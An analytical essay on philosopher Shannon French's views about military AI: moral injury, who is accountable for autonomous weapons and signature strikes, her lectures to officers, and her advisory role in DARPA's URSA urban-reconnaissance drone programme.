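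French's evidence for bias comes from civilian systems, and she gives no case in which biased training data led a military to attack the wrong person. The mechanism is still plausible, and armies may find such errors harder to correct than hospitals do, because a hospital can usually find out whether a patient recovered. A military that does not investigate its strikes may never learn that it killed a farmer, and the mistaken label could remain in its data. Khan's reporting on the air war against ISIS suggests that this worry is realistic.

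### Who answers for harm at a distance

Kibben feared that a soldier who followed bad advice from an AI would say, "AI made me do it." French answered that the soldier might still suffer for it. She said moral injury often comes from feeling betrayed by an authority, and a programmed authority could cause it too. Soldiers might also feel that they should have known better than to listen, which could make the injury worse. So even if an investigation blamed the software, the soldier might not feel absolved.

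A student then asked who would be liable if an AI-assisted decision harmed part of a population. Kibben said people must be accountable for both the programming and the use of AI, but nobody on the panel said who would be liable in a particular case.

In one answer, French leans towards blaming users, saying that she could kill someone with a pencil or a fork and that the moral value lies in how she uses it. In "War and Technology", however, she writes that automated systems are "certainly not amoral", because human choices and flaws shape them. The two remarks are compatible if responsibility extends to the people who choose the data and design the system. But the pencil is then a poor comparison, because the designer of a targeting program helps decide whom it will flag, and a pencil maker has no such role in a stabbing.

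When discussing autonomous weapons, French relies on Elke Schwarz's idea of a "moral vacuum". Schwarz argues that when technology determines that a harm is permissible, nobody may be responsible for the harm. Her example is the signature strike, in which a military attacks people because their pattern of behaviour resembles that of terrorists. Algorithms help identify the pattern, and it may be impossible to check afterwards whether they were right.

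One objection is that the officer who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does, just as an officer who orders an artillery strike is responsible for the shells. This is persuasive when the weapon searches a small area that the officer knows to be free of civilians, but less so when it searches a whole city for hours, because the officer cannot foresee whom it will attack. The officer could still be culpable for taking that risk, but nobody would have decided to kill the particular people who died.

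French uses Schwarz's argument against fully autonomous weapons, but signature strikes can also have a human in the loop. People carried out the air war that Khan investigated, yet the US military systematically failed to investigate the civilian casualties. Human control therefore means someone could be held responsible, but it does not ensure that anyone will investigate.

This is a good argument for civilian oversight, whether or not French has made it. Investigators outside the chain of command could examine what the software displayed, who approved the strike and who died. French does endorse ethical and legal review during development, which could stop a dangerous design before anyone uses it but could not establish who was at fault for a particular strike years later.

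## Lectures to officers and defence researchers

French bases her advice to officers about AI on the argument that fighters need a moral code for their own sake as well as for their victims'. She was making this argument long before she lectured on AI, including to cadets at the US Air Force Academy in a November 2004 lecture that a journal reprinted in 2017.

### Why fighters need limits

*The Code of the Warrior* (French, 2017) starts with a news story about a Marine in Iraq who may have shot an unarmed, wounded insurgent. People were asking whether this was war or murder. French told the cadets that societies condemn murder but also train some of their members to kill. Those members may take only certain lives, in certain ways and for certain reasons, and if they ignore these limits, they become hard to distinguish from murderers.

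Warrior cultures have developed codes, many of them unwritten. French told Army sergeants in 2015 that the code is an expectation rather than a set of rules, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. Fighters also enforce the code on each other. For example, a Roman sentry who fell asleep and let the enemy into camp could expect his own cohort to stone him to death.

French then considers why a fighter should obey. The obvious reason is to protect the innocent. Another is the hope that the enemy will return good treatment, but that reason disappears if the enemy does not. Fear of public opinion is not reliable either, because it may only lead to cover-ups. She thinks the most compelling reason is the damage fighters risk doing to themselves by disobeying.

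French relies mainly on Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American veterans of Vietnam. He concluded that the most severe post-traumatic stress came from experiences that combined violence with a betrayal of "what's right." His term "moral injury" originally referred to betrayal by commanders. Other clinicians later extended it to veterans who felt they had betrayed their own values. French also cites Dave Grossman, an Army officer who interviewed Vietnam veterans. Those who had kept their respect for the Vietnamese seemed to be living happily, while those who still saw them as less than animals could not leave the war behind.

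This evidence comes from interviews and therapy, so it cannot establish cause and effect. Veterans who were recovering well for other reasons may have found it easier to respect a former enemy. The evidence is stronger for the claim that dishonourable acts harm the people who commit them than for the claim that a code prevents the harm.

In *The Warrior's Code Today*, the closing chapter of her book, French (2023) tells a story her father heard from a Second World War fighter pilot. A German airman had killed the pilot's friend while the friend hung from his parachute. The American forced the German to bail out, watched him float down and then shot him in the same way. He first told French's father that it felt good, then admitted he had cried. The experience had haunted him for over forty years.

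Drawing on cases like this, French writes that one of the most dangerous things military trainers can do is let troops think that the code depends on how the enemy behaves. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, she had her Naval Academy students write essays on how they differed from terrorists, then answer a classmate's essay from a terrorist's point of view. The students found the exercise disturbing. She wanted them to see how easily people rationalise murder, so that they could avoid doing the same.

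### What automation does to the argument

French's argument still mostly holds if a machine only recommends a target, because a person still kills and can suffer for it. As French said in Cleveland, bad advice from a trusted system could make the injury worse.

If an autonomous weapon does the killing, the victims still need protection, but there may be no soldier at the scene to protect from moral injury. This weakens the half of the argument that concerns soldiers. A supporter of these weapons could even cite Shay's patients as evidence that killing harms the people who do it and should be left to machines.

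The 2004 lecture contains part of a reply, although it is about people who fire missiles and drop bombs, not AI. French said that the ease with which they can take lives threatens them. Technology separates them from the results and so "cheats" them of the chance to reckon with what they have done. By that reasoning, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon is in more danger than a bomber pilot, because the officer does not even choose the target.

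But Shay treated a different harm. His patients were tormented by what they had done or seen, whereas French fears that people who kill from a distance will feel too little. Indifference to killing is a serious moral failing, but the experiences of traumatised Vietnam veterans are not evidence that autonomous weapons cause it.

French's better reply in the chapter is that someone must answer for a killing. The Nuremberg trials rejected "I was just following orders" as an excuse, she writes, and we should not now accept "the robot acted alone." She says warriors should not be asked to delegate their moral authority to machines. Keeping that responsibility can also make the soldiers she wants to protect feel guilty. Her position is coherent if the code is meant to let people live with having killed, not to spare them from deciding.

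On 25 March 2019, French gave the opening address at the ethics symposium of the Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas, to 1,100 students and other attendees. Sarles (2019), in *Command and General Staff College hosts annual Ethics Symposium*, reports that she contrasted "moral harmony", the idea that there is always a right thing to do, with the Greek idea of moral tragedy, in which every choice may be a bad one. In a moral tragedy, an officer could follow the code and still come home with regrets.

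In the same address, French compared autonomous killer robots to land mines, which she called autonomous killing machines with a history going back hundreds of years. The chapter uses this comparison to argue that new weapons do not require new ethics. That seems right about the principles, but it is hardly a defence of the weapons. French also writes that people consider some weapons vile because they allow no meaningful attempt to distinguish legitimate targets from noncombatants, and a buried mine is an obvious example. An autonomous weapon at least allows such an attempt. But a weapon that moves around and classifies what it finds, unlike a mine that stays where someone put it, can make mistakes in places nobody expected.

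For technology that stops short of full autonomy, French offers a more practical test, which is whether it leaves people free to hold fire. A Navy pilot on the Academy's staff told her about a commander he had admired above all others. Whatever the mission, this man finished his instructions with the same proviso: "unless it doesn't look right." His pilots therefore knew before they took off that they could hold fire, and French is deeply sceptical of any technology that takes that freedom away. A commander could usefully say the same about a computer's recommendation, but saying it to an autonomous weapon would make no sense unless the weapon could recognise that something looked wrong.

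Automation also weakens the way fighters police each other. French tells of an American pilot who broke formation over Tokyo late in the Second World War and machine-gunned civilians at a crowded train station. When his squadron returned, nobody would speak to him, a punishment that would have no effect on a drone. French writes that if people ever create artificial beings capable of independent thought, the rules for human troops must constrain those beings too, but she does not explain what would replace shame and self-respect. For the weapons that exist now, much of the restraint has to come from their designers, who may never meet anyone who has seen the results.

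### The Lahore lecture and other talks to officers

French gave an online lecture, "Ethical decision making: Codes and accountability in the AI era", to the Pakistan Navy War College in Lahore. According to Case Western Reserve University, officers from Pakistan and other countries asked her to speak about *The Code of the Warrior* and the challenges of using AI in military targeting decisions. The university does not report her answers to the officers' questions or say which accusations of war crimes they had in mind. No fuller account from the college or the Pakistani press has turned up.

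The foreign officers may have been students there, since the college trains many officers from other countries. One course had 44 among its graduates, according to Dunya News' *Navy War College holds 54th convocation in Lahore, awards 118 officers*.

French had material relevant to this audience, including a 2017 conference paper, given in Brussels with Maysan Haydar, on restraint in Islamic warfare and the code of Saladin, the twelfth-century Muslim commander. In her closing chapter, she praises him for refusing to sack Jerusalem despite the atrocities of the First Crusade. She also insists that an enemy's crimes never release fighters from their own code, a principle that applies to accusations against any country. It is not known whether she said so in Lahore.

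Even less is known about three of her lectures to American forces. No recording or report of the 2019 lectures at the Army War College and Quantico has turned up, although the title of the Quantico lecture comes closest to the question of how automation affects her argument. Only the title and setting of her 2021 talk to the special operations forum are known. The forum's theme was special operations twenty years after the 2001 attacks, according to Case Western Reserve University.

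French has also returned to the staff college in Kansas. CGSC Foundation's *Keynote Speaker Biography* (2023) names her as keynote speaker for that year's symposium, and CGSC Foundation (2024) lists her remarks titled "The Moral Warrior". It is unclear from the title whether she discussed AI.

On 26 October 2022, French spoke in a DARPA session called "Ethical, Legal, Societal Implications of Decision-making for Autonomous Systems", which lasted 45 minutes, according to DARPA's *Dr. Shannon French*. Diane Staheli, who had managed programmes for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and for Cyber Command, also spoke, according to DARPA's *Ms Diane Staheli*. The roboticist Ronald Arkin was in the same session, according to DARPA's *Dr Ronald Arkin*. French had published her criticism of his case for autonomous weapons that same year. No recording of the session has turned up,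 so it is unclear whether she and Arkin argued about it in person.

### Advising on a DARPA drone

French's best-documented advisory work concerns a DARPA programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). Her curriculum vitae lists nine sessions of its legal, moral and ethical working group between May 2019 and November 2020. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, ran the effort with DARPA. In March 2018, she attended a DARPA ethics workshop on a project called Targeted Neuroplasticity Training.

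URSA was meant to help patrols in cities work out who was a threat. Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) describes how it would work. A drone notices an unknown person in the street, flies in with a warning such as "turn north", and watches what the person does. It may repeat this several times before sending video, the location and a record of the person's responses to a human, who helps decide what to do. The programme's manager, Lt. Col. Philip Root, wanted more autonomy when suspicion was low and more human control as it rose.

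Root brought in ethicists before he had contractors to build the system. An invented example shows why this might matter. A drone shouts a warning in bad Arabic at a woman carrying a child. She freezes, and she still doesn't move when it shouts again. The system could label her "non-compliant" and raise her suspicion score, or it could report that she stood still after two warnings and is holding a child. The second report leaves the patrol to judge her behaviour. An ethicist who saw the design early could easily ask for that report, but once the contractors had built everything around a suspicion score, the change would mean starting again.

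Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who also advised on URSA, said in Defense One's article that he was comfortable with automation that presents facts but less so with automation that makes judgments. French makes nearly the same distinction when she objects to software that labels strangers "hostile". It is unclear whether she raised it in the working group, because the public accounts do not report individual members' contributions there, apart from Scharre's comments to the press.

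Daniels and Williams (2020) give the fullest account of the institute's method in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*. Both worked on the institute's URSA team. They argue that a project needs ethical review "early and often", with a plain-language written record of possible points of failure and gaps in the research. They stress that URSA was not a weapon, but the law of war still affects its design because forces must treat people of unknown status as civilians. If a person's status is uncertain, a system should check with its operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm, and the designers must allow the operator enough time to review the decision.

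French made a more personal case for this work at the Cleveland panel. She said she had weighed in on DARPA projects at various times and took seriously the chance to speak for ethics where the engineers could not. Someone has to do this if designers are to build restraints into machines that cannot limit their own actions.

### Can ethicists change a programme from inside?

The best-known public criticism concerns a different programme, DARPA's ASIMOV, which aims to develop benchmarks for how well autonomous systems follow ethical standards in military use. DARPA says a diverse advisory group guides the programme, but no source was found that lists French as a member.

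The New Republic reports that DARPA budgeted $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million for 2025, and that its contract winners included the weapons makers RTX and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher from a losing team compared this to a headline from *The Onion*, the satirical newspaper. When the magazine asked Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he replied, "I mean, they do anyway."

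Asaro also doubts that anyone can measure ethics this way. A program can practise chess billions of times, but people develop moral character over a lifetime by sometimes making bad decisions and learning from them. French treats virtue as a habit, so she would presumably have some sympathy with this view. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, replied that the agency was not assuming a computer could capture ethics. She thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether one can.

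Asaro's point about measurement has little force against URSA's working group, whose job was to advise people, not to score a machine's morals. His point about who sets the terms is harder to dismiss. Daniels and Williams, whose research DARPA funded, say one benefit of early review is that it heads off ethical concerns that could later prevent deployment. That may mean fixing the problems, which would be good, but it may also mean that the advisers help a programme pass its later reviews while nobody asks whether it should exist. Ethical problems can even become a reason for more funding, since each one gives researchers something new to solve.

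Defenders of ethicists' involvement argue persuasively that contractors will build these systems with or without them, and that outsiders often learn about a design too late to change it. In Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a scholar with inside knowledge of DARPA's research says the agency is expanding its efforts to address ethical problems from the earliest stage.

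Evidence that the advice made a difference is missing. Root called the ethicists' early analysis "absolutely essential" and said he knew URSA would be far more ethical, but that was in March 2019, well before its planned field tests. Neither he nor Daniels and Williams name a feature the advisers removed or a test they stopped. Publishing the paper trail that Daniels and Williams recommend would let outsiders check, although DARPA would probably have to keep some of it secret.
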